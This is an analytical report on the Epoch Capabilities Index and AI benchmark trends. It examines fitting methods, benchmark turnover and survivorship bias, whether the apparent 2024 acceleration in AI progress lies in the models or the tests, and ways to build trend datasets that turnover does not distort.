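The newer counts come from Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI runs 13 of the 59 benchmarks itself and takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards and for the other 14 from developers' reports. It rescales scores to account for guessing and known errors. For example, about 40% of the problems in the old version of FrontierMath's hardest tier had errors, so a raw score of 30% on that version counts as 50%.

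The benchmarks included in the index also change. Five that Ho and colleagues listed in 2025 are missing from the current list: CommonSenseQA 2, the Factorio Learning Environment, LiveBench, OSUniverse and VideoMME. Newer versions have replaced two others, Terminal-Bench and WeirdML.

In November 2026, Epoch AI also began fitting the index with a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each unknown instead of a single best estimate. Emilia Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gave better-justified uncertainty estimates as one reason for the change. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the new version also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others and assumes that scores vary less near 0% and 100%. Only scores between 10% and 90% now count toward the minimum of four per model.

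Epoch AI illustrates the effect of slope with two tests of equal difficulty. WeirdML, which asks models to write code for unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08 on the current scale, and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. As a model's index value rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Someone plotting raw scores would see more than twice as much progress on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML.

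Saturated tests can still cause trouble in the new version. Its formula for random variation can't handle a score of 100%, so Epoch AI enters perfect scores as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. The shape of the score curve may explain this, since at ARC-AGI's slope a score of 99.9% matches a capability 33 points above the test's difficulty, while 99% matches one only 22 points above it. Under least squares the choice would hardly have mattered, because a prediction of 99% is only one percentage point from a perfect score.

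### A test on simulated models

Ho and colleagues tested whether their method would detect a sudden acceleration by using simulated data in which they knew when it occurred. In the simulation, capability rises in a straight line until a set date, such as the start of 2027, and then rises faster. The difficulty of new benchmarks keeps rising at capability's initial rate. The example settings have 600 models and 30 benchmarks spread over ten years. Each model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers keep only scores between 5% and 95%.

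They then fitted the index to these scores and drew a line with one bend through the frontier models, estimating the position of the bend from the data. The method detected an acceleration if the slope increased by more than a chosen factor after the bend.

With moderate noise and all models speeding up, the method detected a doubling of speed within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and increasing it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection also took longer when only a quarter of the models sped up.

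In simulations with no change of speed, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Suppose that one dataset in ten contains a real doubling of speed and the method never misses it. Out of 100 datasets, there would be 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be real. Epoch AI's summary describes the detection as reliable, but Ho and colleagues are more careful in the paper and recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

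The simulation also leaves out most of what makes turnover misleading. Ho and colleagues describe trends in capability and difficulty but none in slopes, so new tests don't get steeper when progress slows or shallower when it speeds up. The 5%–95% rule imitates selection on difficulty, but the simulation has no selection on progress. It adds new tests on schedule whatever the models do, and it doesn't add harder ones in response to an acceleration or drop a test because its scores have stalled.

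Random assignment also favors the method, because it makes a model from any year as likely to be run on an old test as a new one, whereas real evaluators mostly run new models on new tests. A simulation designed to test the effect of benchmark turnover would give each model the tests that were popular when that model was released, let slopes change with the pace of progress, and remove some of the tests on which scores improve slowly.

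### Why dropping benchmarks at random isn't enough

With the real data, Ho and colleagues checked whether their estimated growth rate depended on which benchmarks they included. They refitted the index 100 times, each time dropping a random selection of benchmarks. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the original 0.55, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. This is good evidence that the trend doesn't come from one or two unusual tests.

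But benchmarks don't leave real datasets at random. Suppose an index combines 20 benchmarks with equal slopes. Ten test skills on which models gain 0.8 units a year, and the other ten test skills on which models gain 0.2. If the index gives both groups equal weight, it rises by about 0.5 units a year. Dropping half of the benchmarks at random usually leaves some of each kind, so the typical rise stays near 0.5. Dropping the ten on which models improve slowly increases the yearly rise to 0.8.

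If the slow benchmarks had disappeared before anyone compiled the data, every random selection would also give 0.8. The results would agree more closely than they did with all 20 benchmarks, so the wrong answer would look more reliable. Similarly, no number of random samples from the five surviving investment funds in the earlier example would reveal the five that closed.

Zhu's study of AI prices shows how much a less random removal of benchmarks can matter. It uses a capability scale similar to the ECI, with ten benchmarks linking older and newer models. When Zhu excluded six of the ten because of possible contamination, the part of the price decline that came from rising capability shrank to about half under two of the three methods of handling measurement error. Under the third, the change was smaller and could have been zero.

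Ho and colleagues came closer to testing selection by comparing nine benchmarks on which a leading developer had published scores with ten on which none had, all from 2024 or later. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This suggests that developers weren't greatly inflating their models' apparent capability by tuning them for the tests they report. It is weaker evidence about turnover, because it compares levels rather than growth rates, and because even the ten unreported benchmarks had enough results to be included in the data.

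The starting date affected the estimated growth rate more than random removal did. When Ho and colleagues added the sparse results from before 2023, the rate fell to 0.42 units a year, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.46. Progress may have been slower in those years, or the early estimates may be poor.

### Thin overlap between generations

The worked example joined two tests perfectly because its scores contained no noise. If R had scored 92% instead of 88% on the old test, which was nearly saturated, R's estimated capability would be 2.4 and the new test's slope would fall from 2 to 1.4. S's estimated capability would then rise from 3 to 3.9, even though S never took the old test.

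The link between an old test and its successor is typically weak, because models that take both tend to score near the ceiling of one or the floor of the other. Errors can also build up, since a mistake about one test's slope changes the size of the unit for every later test that depends on it. If three successive links each made the unit 10% too large, distances measured at the end of the chain would be off by about a third.

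Few benchmarks can link distant generations of models. Zhu required a linking benchmark to have at least ten scores from models on each side of July 1, 2024, and to still distinguish between the later models. Only ten of 64 benchmarks qualified. Developers supplied 40% of the scores on those ten, compared with 19% on the rest, so the link between generations relies most on the scores that are hardest to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* names the lack of benchmarks that span many model releases as the limiting factor in its analysis.

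When a model has scores on both the old and new versions of FrontierMath, the ECI uses only the new one. This keeps the index from counting nearly the same problems twice, but it also means that no model links the two versions directly, so the fit has to connect them through other benchmarks.

Epoch AI answers that the index doesn't depend on a single chain of tests. Most models have scores on several tests, so many chains connect an old model to a new one, and errors in different chains partly cancel. This is one reason for requiring at least four scores per model. When Ho and colleagues lowered the minimum, most estimates stayed similar, but more models had implausibly high or low values.

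These routes help less if the errors are all in the same direction, as they might be if developers had tuned their models for most of the linking tests. In a joint fit, new results can also change old estimates. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a model's index value may shift slightly even when nobody has retested the model.

### New tests known mainly from failures

A new benchmark often enters the data when nearly every model fails it, and its difficulty is hard to estimate from such low scores. Suppose two models with known capabilities of 2.0 and 2.35 score 1% and 2% on a new test. Fitting the curve to these scores gives a slope of about 2 and a difficulty of 4.3. If the second model had scored 3% instead, the slope would be 3.2 and the difficulty 3.4. That difference of one percentage point lowers the estimated difficulty by nearly 0.9 units, equivalent to more than a year and a half of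 progress at Ho and colleagues' rate.

A model that scored 50% would have a capability of 4.3 on the first estimate and 3.4 on the second. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests for this reason. The first strong scores on such a test could make a new model look too capable until more results arrived, which is a problem for anyone using the index to spot an acceleration early.

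Epoch AI's index has some protection against this. A new model gets an index value only if it has scores on several tests in their informative range, and those scores limit how far one test with a wrong difficulty estimate can shift the value. The Bayesian version also shows uncertainty more fully than a single estimate would. But recent models are often scored on many new tests at once, and the difficulty estimates for those tests may share the same error.

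### One curve for every benchmark

The fit can separate steeper tests from faster progress because it assumes that every benchmark's score curve has the same shape. Each curve can be shifted or stretched, but going from 50% to 60% always takes the same fraction of the capability gain needed to go from 10% to 90%. Real tests may not meet this assumption, since one may have many medium tasks and a few very hard ones, while another has two clusters of difficulty with nothing in between.

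Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. It explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the S-curve, and both did similarly well at predicting scores left out of the fit. Epoch AI therefore has some grounds for saying that its predictions don't depend on the exact curve.

Distances on the scale, however, depend on whether the fit uses the straight line or the S-curve. A gain from 88% to 98% requires the same increase in capability as a gain from 50% to 60% with the straight line, but almost five times as much with the S-curve. Combining many tests reduces this disagreement, because a model near the ceiling of one test is usually in the middle of another. Combining them doesn't help if the newer tests as a group have a different shape from the older ones, because the fit would then turn that difference into a change in the apparent pace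 of progress.

Accurate predictions of benchmark scores don't show that an index has the distances between models right. You could stretch the upper half of the capability scale to twice its length and redraw each benchmark's curve to match. Every predicted score would stay the same, but recent progress would look twice as fast. Unless we assume the curves share a common shape, we can learn little from the data beyond the order of the models.

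Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. The scale is linear within the model, but only because of the shared curve.

Ho and colleagues checked their capability estimates against time horizons, a measure based on how long people take to complete tasks that an AI model can do at a given success rate. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models and tested it on the others. The capability estimates explained 85% of the variation, compared with 75% for scores on GPQA Diamond alone. This is evidence that the index measures something broader than skill at one exam. It doesn't establish that equal steps on the index are equal gains in capability, since a logarithm is itself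 a choice of scale. The comparison is also less independent today, because time horizons are now among the 59 benchmarks in the index.

### Skills and tests that the index misses

A single capability number works best when models improve at everything together, and to a large extent they do. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, analysed 96 model configurations that had scores on the same twelve benchmarks. When Zhu described the scores with three underlying factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and the standard tests favoured keeping only that one. However, using all three factors gave better predictions of benchmarks left out of the analysis with the linear methods that predicted best, though not with methods based on decision trees, where the single factor did better.

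Ho and colleagues found similar exceptions. On the software test SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its estimated capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a picture was taken. If the people compiling the index replaced image tests with coding tests, Claude models would rise in it without having changed.

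A benchmark's influence on the index also depends on how many entries it has. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. Each new version or extra tier of a popular benchmark can therefore pull the index toward the skills it tests. FrontierMath has four entries in the current list, although any one model has scores for at most two of them.

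The effect of losing a slow benchmark from an index depends on why its scores rose slowly. If the test covered a wide range of capability, the fit already allows for the slow rise, so losing the test makes the estimates less precise but doesn't bias them toward fast progress. If models were improving less at a particular skill, losing the test removes that skill from the average, as in the example with 20 benchmarks. A simple average of scores goes wrong in both cases, so the index is still an improvement.

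Epoch AI's own tests and independent leaderboards make it harder for developers to hide poor scores on benchmarks Epoch AI tracks. But they can't supply scores on benchmarks that nobody runs, and Epoch AI's preference for widely used tests makes those benchmarks unlikely to enter the index. ActivityNet and EgoSchema, the older video tests, aren't in the index, and VideoMME is no longer in it. If progress in understanding video had stalled, the ECI could keep rising and barely reflect the stall.

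## Was the acceleration of 2024 in the models or in the benchmarks?

The acceleration was probably in both. Models seem to have started improving faster in 2024 at mathematics, programming and other work that takes many steps. But test-makers were also releasing many new benchmarks for those skills, which may have made the acceleration look larger and more general than it was. Nobody appears to have published an analysis that separates the two effects.

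### The bend in the data

When Ho and colleagues ran their acceleration detector on real scores, it identified a change in slope in April 2024. Frontier capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 units a year afterward, or 1.95 times as fast. That was just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. The result is only suggestive by itself, given how often the method raised false alarms in simulations.

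METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a similar change in time horizons, which rate models by how long the tasks they can complete take people. At the 50% success rate METR mainly uses, a model with a one-hour horizon would finish about half of the tasks that take people an hour. METR's data suggest that the doubling time for horizons fell from seven months to four.

Ho and colleagues also fitted a formula that converts capability into a time horizon:

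time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

By this formula, the horizon doubles every 6.4 months when growth is 0.352 units a year, and every 3.3 months when growth is 0.689 units a year. These doubling times match METR's figures, but the formula comes from METR's results, so the two sets of figures are not fully independent.

Epoch AI has since estimated the change twice on the current ECI scale.

| Measure | Before | After | Speedup |
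|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' capability scale | 0.352 units a year | 0.689 units a year | 1.95× |
| METR's time horizons | Doubling in 7 months | Doubling in 4 months | 1.75× |
| ECI, data to December 2025 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.85× |
| ECI, data to September 2026 | 6.4 points a year (non-reasoning models) | 14.2 points a year (reasoning models) | 2.2× |

The estimate from data to December 2025 covers 149 models, but only the 17 that set a record determined the trend. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the speedup, and the bend could have come at any time from March 2023 to August 2024. A bent line still fit the data better than a straight one in 80% to 90% of 2,000 resampled datasets, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra complexity. A similar analysis of METR's time horizons found a smaller speedup of 40%, in October 2024.

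### The case for the models

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted later results, to test whether reasoning models explain the bend. It did this for the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests and an index built from WeirdML.

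Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, gave the best predictions on the first three measures. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Gradually accelerating curves sometimes predicted about as well, so the evidence for an acceleration is stronger than the evidence for a sudden break. Epoch AI also cautions that "reasoning models" is shorthand for several changes made within a few months of one another. Developers let models use more computation per answer, relied more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and had models write out their reasoning.

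The acceleration could have come with the first reasoning models in September 2024, even though the estimated bend was five months earlier, in April, and Epoch AI's interval for the date ends in August. That analysis required the lines before and after the bend to meet, so it couldn't show a sudden jump. On Epoch AI's newer trend lines, the reasoning models started 4.7 points above the others in September 2024 and then gained on them by 7.8 points a year. Extended backwards, the two lines cross 4.7/7.8 = 0.6 years earlier, in February 2024. A fit that can't show a jump would therefore tend to put the bend months too early, and April is about what we should expect if the real change came in September.

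Pairs of models from the same developer give more direct evidence. These scores all come from one version of the ECI.

| Without reasoning | ECI | With reasoning | ECI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 129.1 | o1-preview (September 2024) | 135.8 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 134.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 141.8 | 7.5 |
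| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January 2025) | 136.2 | 1.0 |

DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as V3 and released it less than a month later, yet the gap between their scores equals about a year of progress at the old rate. A gradual change in the benchmarks would not easily explain that. The Gemini pair is an exception, although the score for Gemini 2.0 Flash is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 124 to 137.

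These gaps depend on which skills the index tests. R1 would have a smaller lead over V3 on an index made mostly of factual questions than on one full of competition mathematics. The pairs are good evidence that reasoning training made models much better at something, but not of how broad the improvement was.

### How steeper tests can bend a straight line

The EA Forum essay discussed earlier offers another explanation for the bend. If newer tests are steeper than older ones, and the measurement method doesn't fully adjust for that, steady progress will look like an acceleration.

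Suppose capability grows by exactly one unit a year. For the first two years, evaluators use a shallow test with a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1. They then switch to a steep test with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 2. They know how difficult both tests are but wrongly assume that both have a slope of 1.5, so they estimate capability as

estimated capability = difficulty + ln(score / (1 − score)) / 1.5

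| Year | True capability | Test | Score | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Shallow | 27% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | Shallow | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | Shallow | 73% | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2 | Steep | 12% | 1.67 |
| 3 | 3 | Steep | 50% | 3.00 |
| 4 | 4 | Steep | 88% | 4.33 |

In a year, the score on the shallow test rises less than the evaluators expect, so they estimate a gain of only 0.67 units. The score on the steep test rises more than they expect, so they estimate a gain of 1.33 units. Progress seems to double in year 2, although the models are improving at the same rate. The two tests give the same estimate in the year of the switch, so comparing them that year would not reveal the mistake.

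With the correct slopes, the estimates would be 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the bend would disappear.

### Newer benchmarks in the ECI

The essay reports that benchmarks released from 2024 onward have slopes averaging about 1.5 times those of older ones in the ECI. The ratio is about two when the fit omits regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme estimates. Many of the new tests cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which one would expect reasoning models to be good at.

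The ECI corrects for differences in slope by estimating one for each benchmark, so it already attributes some of the faster rise in scores to the tests. Without this correction, a twofold difference in slope could produce almost the whole 1.95-fold acceleration. The steeper slopes estimated for the newer tests may simply mean that the correction is working. The essay's explanation can be right only if the correction is too small.

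Regularization might explain part of the acceleration. Suppose the new tests are twice as steep as the old ones, but the regularization penalty holds their estimated slopes to 1.5 times. The index would then overstate growth on the new tests by a factor of 2/1.5, or about a third. Correcting for this would cut the acceleration from 1.95-fold to about 1.5-fold. The real error could be much smaller, because slopes estimated without the penalty are noisier and not necessarily closer to the truth. A more direct check would be to see whether the acceleration shrinks when the penalty is removed, but the essay doesn't report this.

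A change in the skills being tested could also exaggerate the acceleration. Suppose models were gaining 0.35 units a year at both factual recall and reasoning, and in 2024 the rate for reasoning doubled to 0.7 while the rate for recall stayed the same. An index that weighted the two skills equally would rise 50% faster than before. If newer tests measured only reasoning, the index would rise twice as fast. The acceleration at reasoning would be real in both cases, but a reader of the second index might wrongly assume that it applied to both skills.

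The essay describes this kind of shift as plausible but its evidence as far from conclusive. In the comments, its author concedes that the shift might be appropriate. If the most important abilities depend more on reasoning as models become more capable, an index that moves toward reasoning tests may reflect what people care about.

### METR's short and long tasks

METR tests models on its whole suite of tasks instead of replacing tests as models improve, but an effect like turnover can still influence its result because the suite combines several collections. Roughly the easiest quarter of the tasks are very short ones called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA). Most of the rest are longer programming, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks from a collection called HCAST. Once models have mastered the SWAA tasks, further progress shows up almost entirely on HCAST, much as if METR had switched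 benchmarks.

According to the essay, the share of tasks that the best models complete starts rising faster at about 25%, close to where SWAA ends and HCAST begins. There is good reason to expect a steeper rise on HCAST, because its tasks are long and, as with the all-or-nothing scoring described earlier, a model that gets one step wrong fails the task. If a task requires ten steps, raising a model's success rate on each step from 90% to 95% raises its chance of completing the task from about 35% to about 60%.

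METR fits one S-curve to a model's results on tasks of all lengths, so the curve is a compromise between the two collections. The essay's example is Claude Opus 4.6. If you change the data so that the model succeeds at every short task it failed, its estimated horizon falls by about 25%, even though the model now looks more reliable. Without those failures, the fitted curve is steeper and drops below 50% at a shorter task length.

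If the essay is right, the ECI and METR's time horizons don't corroborate each other. Both moved from simpler tests to tests of multi-step work at around the same time, so the same distortion could affect both.

However, the Opus example suggests that the distortion in METR's horizons is fairly small. A 25% cut in a horizon is about 0.4 of a doubling, or less than two months of progress at the newer rate. Over two years, a four-month doubling time gives six doublings and a seven-month doubling time gives about three and a half, so an error of 0.4 of a doubling would explain only a small part of the difference. The error might be limited because METR's main measure is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and in the worked example the estimates are correct at a score of 50% even with the wrong slope. Larger errors are possible for models whose horizons are longer than most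 of the tasks in the suite.

METR has revised its measurements since the original finding. Epoch AI's April 2026 report used version 1.1 of the horizons and still found strong evidence of acceleration. This makes the result less likely to come from a peculiarity of the original version, though it doesn't resolve the objection about combining short and long tasks.

The newest horizons are harder to interpret. They had reached about 17 hours by April 2026, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable, according to Globaia. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

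### WeirdML and the mathematics tests

WeirdML gives some support to the explanation that the 2024 acceleration came from benchmark turnover. A single straight line fits its index best, with no acceleration. The essay treats WeirdML as a control because it doesn't switch from old tests to new ones, but only a rough one because it is a single benchmark with a fairly low slope.

WeirdML is informative here because its slope stays the same throughout, not because the slope is low. If models had started improving at everything twice as fast, scores on any single test, steep or shallow, should eventually have climbed twice as fast too, once we allow for the shape of the curve.

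Epoch AI suggests two reasons why WeirdML might not show an acceleration. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated on training models for such conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The lack of a visible acceleration on WeirdML is therefore weak evidence against a general acceleration, and even weaker evidence against one limited to the kinds of work that developers were training models to do.

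The mathematics index gives stronger evidence that the acceleration was in the models. It combines MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath with results from another collection of mathematics contests. Epoch AI estimated a difficulty and slope for each question, not just for each benchmark. Because every question is mathematical, a shift from factual recall to reasoning across different subjects can't explain the acceleration Epoch AI found.

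But the mathematics tests changed too. Of the main tests in the index, only MATH Level 5 dates from before 2024, and its slope is about 30% to 40% lower than those of the newer tests. The essay's author thinks the bend in the mathematics index looks smaller than the one in the ECI, which would fit the idea that a smaller change in slopes produces a smaller bend, but admits this may be wishful thinking. The comparison relies on reading a graph, and a smaller bend could also mean that progress sped up less in mathematics than in programming.

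The areas where Epoch AI found an acceleration, mathematics and programming, are also ones where a computer can easily check whether an answer is correct or a program works. This makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. This explanation attributes the acceleration to the models, while the essay attributes it to the benchmarks, but both explanations predict nearly the same pattern, with a strong acceleration in mathematics and programming and perhaps little or none elsewhere.

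### Checks that nobody seems to have run

A commenter on the essay proposed estimating each model's capability using only benchmarks that existed when the model came out, since nobody could have designed those in response to it. If the bend in the ECI remained, new tests would be a much less likely cause. The commenter also suggested letting a benchmark's slope differ between models released before and after it.

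The main problem with using only older benchmarks is that they provide little useful data, because many were already close to saturation when the model came out. A weaker bend might then reflect either a real correction or extra noise. The essay proposes alternatives, including an index made only of benchmarks with similar slopes and a rating of each benchmark by how much multi-step reasoning it requires. The ratings could show whether benchmarks that require more reasoning also have steeper slopes.

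The main critic of the finding expects the acceleration to remain if the index is refitted with a different S-curve, and to shrink only mildly if it is refitted with only older benchmarks. But the critic wouldn't treat those results as confirmation, because the deeper objection is that no benchmark score has a reliable unit of capability. Refitting the index can't answer that objection, although it could show whether benchmark turnover is responsible for much of the acceleration.

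No one appears to have published such a refit, and neither Epoch AI nor METR appears to have replied publicly to the essay's argument. The essay thanks Alex Barry, who heads capabilities tracking at Epoch AI, for thoroughly reviewing an earlier draft, but notes that this doesn't imply agreement.

Epoch AI also switched the index to a Bayesian fit in November 2026, which shifted scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That is small beside the rise of more than 30 points since early 2024, so the acceleration probably doesn't depend on the old fitting method. But the new method uses the same collection of benchmarks, so the switch doesn't test whether the choice of benchmarks caused the acceleration.

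### The trend since 2024

The faster pace has continued. In data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier had risen in a roughly straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. By then, thirteen reasoning models had each set a new record, from o1-mini at 137 to Claude Fable 5 at 162.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. The September trend line had predicted about 168 for that date, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174, which put the new record about five months ahead of the trend. Bogaart and colleagues say AI's growing contribution to AI research might be speeding up progress, but note that the score is "just one data point". The comparison with the September trend is also slightly inexact because the fitting method changed.

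Some evidence of a further acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. Globaia reports that METR, in an assessment published on November 5, 2026, estimated that progress there had about doubled. The benchmark trend in that assessment uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, so the same question arises about which tests the index includes.

High scores on the ECI also don't guarantee good performance on ordinary work. Epoch AI's Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that the organisation's staff do. None of the models, not even the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

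## How can a trend dataset be built so that turnover does not mislead?

The surest protection is to choose benchmarks before anyone knows how models will score on them, and then keep running them on every leading model for years. This is expensive, and nobody can do it for the past. For existing data, compilers can rerun abandoned tests, link old tests to new ones more carefully, and report a range of possible trends where results are missing.

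### A fixed panel

A fixed panel is a set of benchmarks that someone chooses once and runs on every later model, whatever the scores. Turnover can't distort its trend because the tests stay the same. But for the panel to last, some of its tests must be far too hard for the models that exist when it is chosen.

In World A from the earlier example, frontier models gain one unit of capability a year, and scores on a test with a slope of 2.2 take two years to rise from 10% to 90%. Five such tests, with difficulties of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, would cover about ten years, and the average score across them would rise by about 10 points a year. If capability growth halved, the average would rise by about 5 points a year, and there would be no new, steeper tests to hide the slowdown.

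Writing the fifth test at the start is the hard part, since models would score below 10% on it for eight years. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that many people can write and check questions of easy or medium difficulty, so more of them are easy to produce. But a panel made only of such questions would become too easy as models improved.

Compilers can watch for saturation by measuring how widely scores vary among models released at about the same time, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) does for 14 benchmarks and 39 models from 2019 to 2025. Scores on the 14 benchmarks passed 90% at different times, so a panel that mixes old and new tests can stay useful after some of them saturate. However, the study's scores come from published reports and outside evaluations rather than from one team running every test on every model.

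Running a panel of 20 benchmarks on 50 new models a year would cost $190,000 at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $190 a run. A panel also gets out of date. A compiler who chose one in 2019 would probably have left out long tasks for AI agents, which now make up much of what developers test. Price statisticians have the same problem with fixed lists of goods. The IMF's *Temporarily and Permanently Missing Prices and Quality Change*, a draft chapter for a manual on consumer price indices, warns that a static sample becomes less and less representative of what people buy. One answer is to start a new panel every few years and run it alongside the old one for a while. Keeping the questions private would also help, because the longer a panel runs, the more time public questions have to leak into training data.

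### Rerunning dropped benchmarks

Someone who takes over an incomplete dataset can draw a random sample of the benchmarks that stopped receiving results and run today's best models on them. The sample has to be random because people choosing which old benchmarks to revive may pick the famous ones. If a benchmark's last recorded score was 30% in 2021, the new results would show whether performance stayed near that level or improved after people stopped recording it.

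Rerunning a benchmark on current models gives only the total gain. If the score is now 80%, it has risen by an average of 10 points a year since 2021, but the whole increase might have come in 2025. Running older models too would help date the gain, but this is possible only for models whose weights people can still download, not for those that companies never released.

Most of the cost may be staff time, because old benchmarks often come with code that no longer works. The resulting scores could be too high if some of the answers have been online for years. They could also be too low if nobody tries to get the models' best performance, as happened at first with GPT-4o on ARC-AGI.

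### How to bound a trend when results are missing

Until someone does the reruns, a compiler can still calculate how much the missing results could matter. Suppose a dataset has 100 benchmarks but progress curves for only 17, the same share that Ott and colleagues were able to classify in their census. Scores on those 17 rise by 30 points a year. A record can't fall, so the other 83 gained at least 0 points a year. If none of them rose faster than the 17, they gained at most 30. The limits for the true average are

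lowest = (17 × 30 + 83 × 0) / 100 = 5.1 points a year

highest = (17 × 30 + 83 × 30) / 100 = 30 points a year

A chart of the available curves would show 30, the very top of the range. In general, its error is

error = share missing × (average gain on observed tests − average gain on missing tests)

If the missing tests gained 10 points a year, the chart would be too high by 0.83 × 20 = 16.6 points, and the true average would be 13.4. According to the IMF chapter, the bias in a price index likewise depends on the share of items that are missing and the difference in price change between old items and their replacements.

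More information narrows the range.

| What the compiler knows about the 83 | Range for the average (points a year) |
|---|---|
| They gained between 0 and 30 points a year | 5.1 to 30 |
| 40 of them had already reached 80% two years ago | 5.1 to 22 |
| A random 20 of them gained 9 points a year on average when rerun | About 9 to 16 |

The second row uses the fact that a score of 80% can rise by at most 20 points, or 10 a year over two years. The third row gives a 95% confidence interval, assuming that yearly gains vary between benchmarks with a standard deviation of 10 points. Even 20 reruns would remove more than two-thirds of the uncertainty.

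The upper limit of 30 is an assumption. Models may have mastered some of the missing tests almost at once, and if scores on those tests could have risen by up to 50 points a year, the highest possible average would be 46.6.

Acceleration is harder to bound. Suppose that all 100 benchmarks had results in the first year and gained 13.8 points on average, but only the 17 had results in the second. The average gain in the second year could then be anywhere from 5.1 to 30 points, so the rate of progress could have halved or doubled.

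### Following every benchmark from one year

Mutual fund researchers reduced a similar problem by including defunct funds in their data. Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, followed every fund that existed at the end of 1976. When a fund merged with another, they used the merger terms to calculate its return.

*Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) covers all known diversified stock funds from 1962 to 1995. Of the 2,071 funds, 725 had disappeared, and these had underperformed the survivors by about 4 percentage points a year. Leaving them out raised the average annual return by 0.07 points in one-year samples and by about 1 point in samples longer than 15 years. An earlier working paper with the same title (Carhart, 1997) lists other researchers' estimates of 0.8 and 1.4 points, both based on ten-year periods.

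Carhart and colleagues showed mathematically that if one bad year were enough to close a fund, the bias would be the same over any period. If funds close after several poor years, which fits the evidence better, the bias typically grows with the length of the sample, though ever more slowly. Developers may likewise abandon a benchmark after a long stall rather than after one disappointing model. If so, charts covering many years would be more distorted than short ones. The sizes of the fund biases don't carry over to AI, because funds disappeared at an average rate of only 3.6% a year and benchmarks seem to drop out much faster.

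To use this method for AI, a compiler would list every benchmark published in, say, 2027 that met a rule written in advance, or draw a random sample if there were too many to run. A team would then run the same few leading models on all of them every year, including benchmarks that nobody else used. Running five models on 100 benchmarks would cost $95,000 a year at the agent leaderboard's average cost per run, and probably less if many of the tests had short answers. When a corrected version replaced a benchmark, the team would run some models on both versions, much as Elton and colleagues followed funds through mergers.

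This would include tests that never became popular, tests that stalled, and tests that models had already mastered when the tests were published. But it couldn't undo the screening of questions before publication. It also wouldn't show by itself whether progress was faster on 2030 benchmarks than on 2027 ones, because scores on the newer tests might rise more for the same improvement in ability.

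Researchers could build a rougher version for the past by using the archived Papers with Code tables to list the benchmarks in use in 2020, then rerunning a random sample of them. The list would miss any benchmarks the site's contributors had overlooked.

### Using only tests older than the model

The proposal from the dispute over 2024 was to score each model only on benchmarks released before it. This requires no new evaluations, only a release date for every benchmark and model.

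The rule might leave few useful tests. Zhu's study of AI prices gives release dates for 43 of its benchmarks, and 24 of those were released before o1-preview. But 17 of the 24 date from 2022 or earlier, and many of these were easy for leading models by the time o1-preview came out. The estimate for o1-preview would depend heavily on the other seven, which include GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified. The rule also does not reduce contamination and may make it worse, because it favours tests whose questions have been available for longer.

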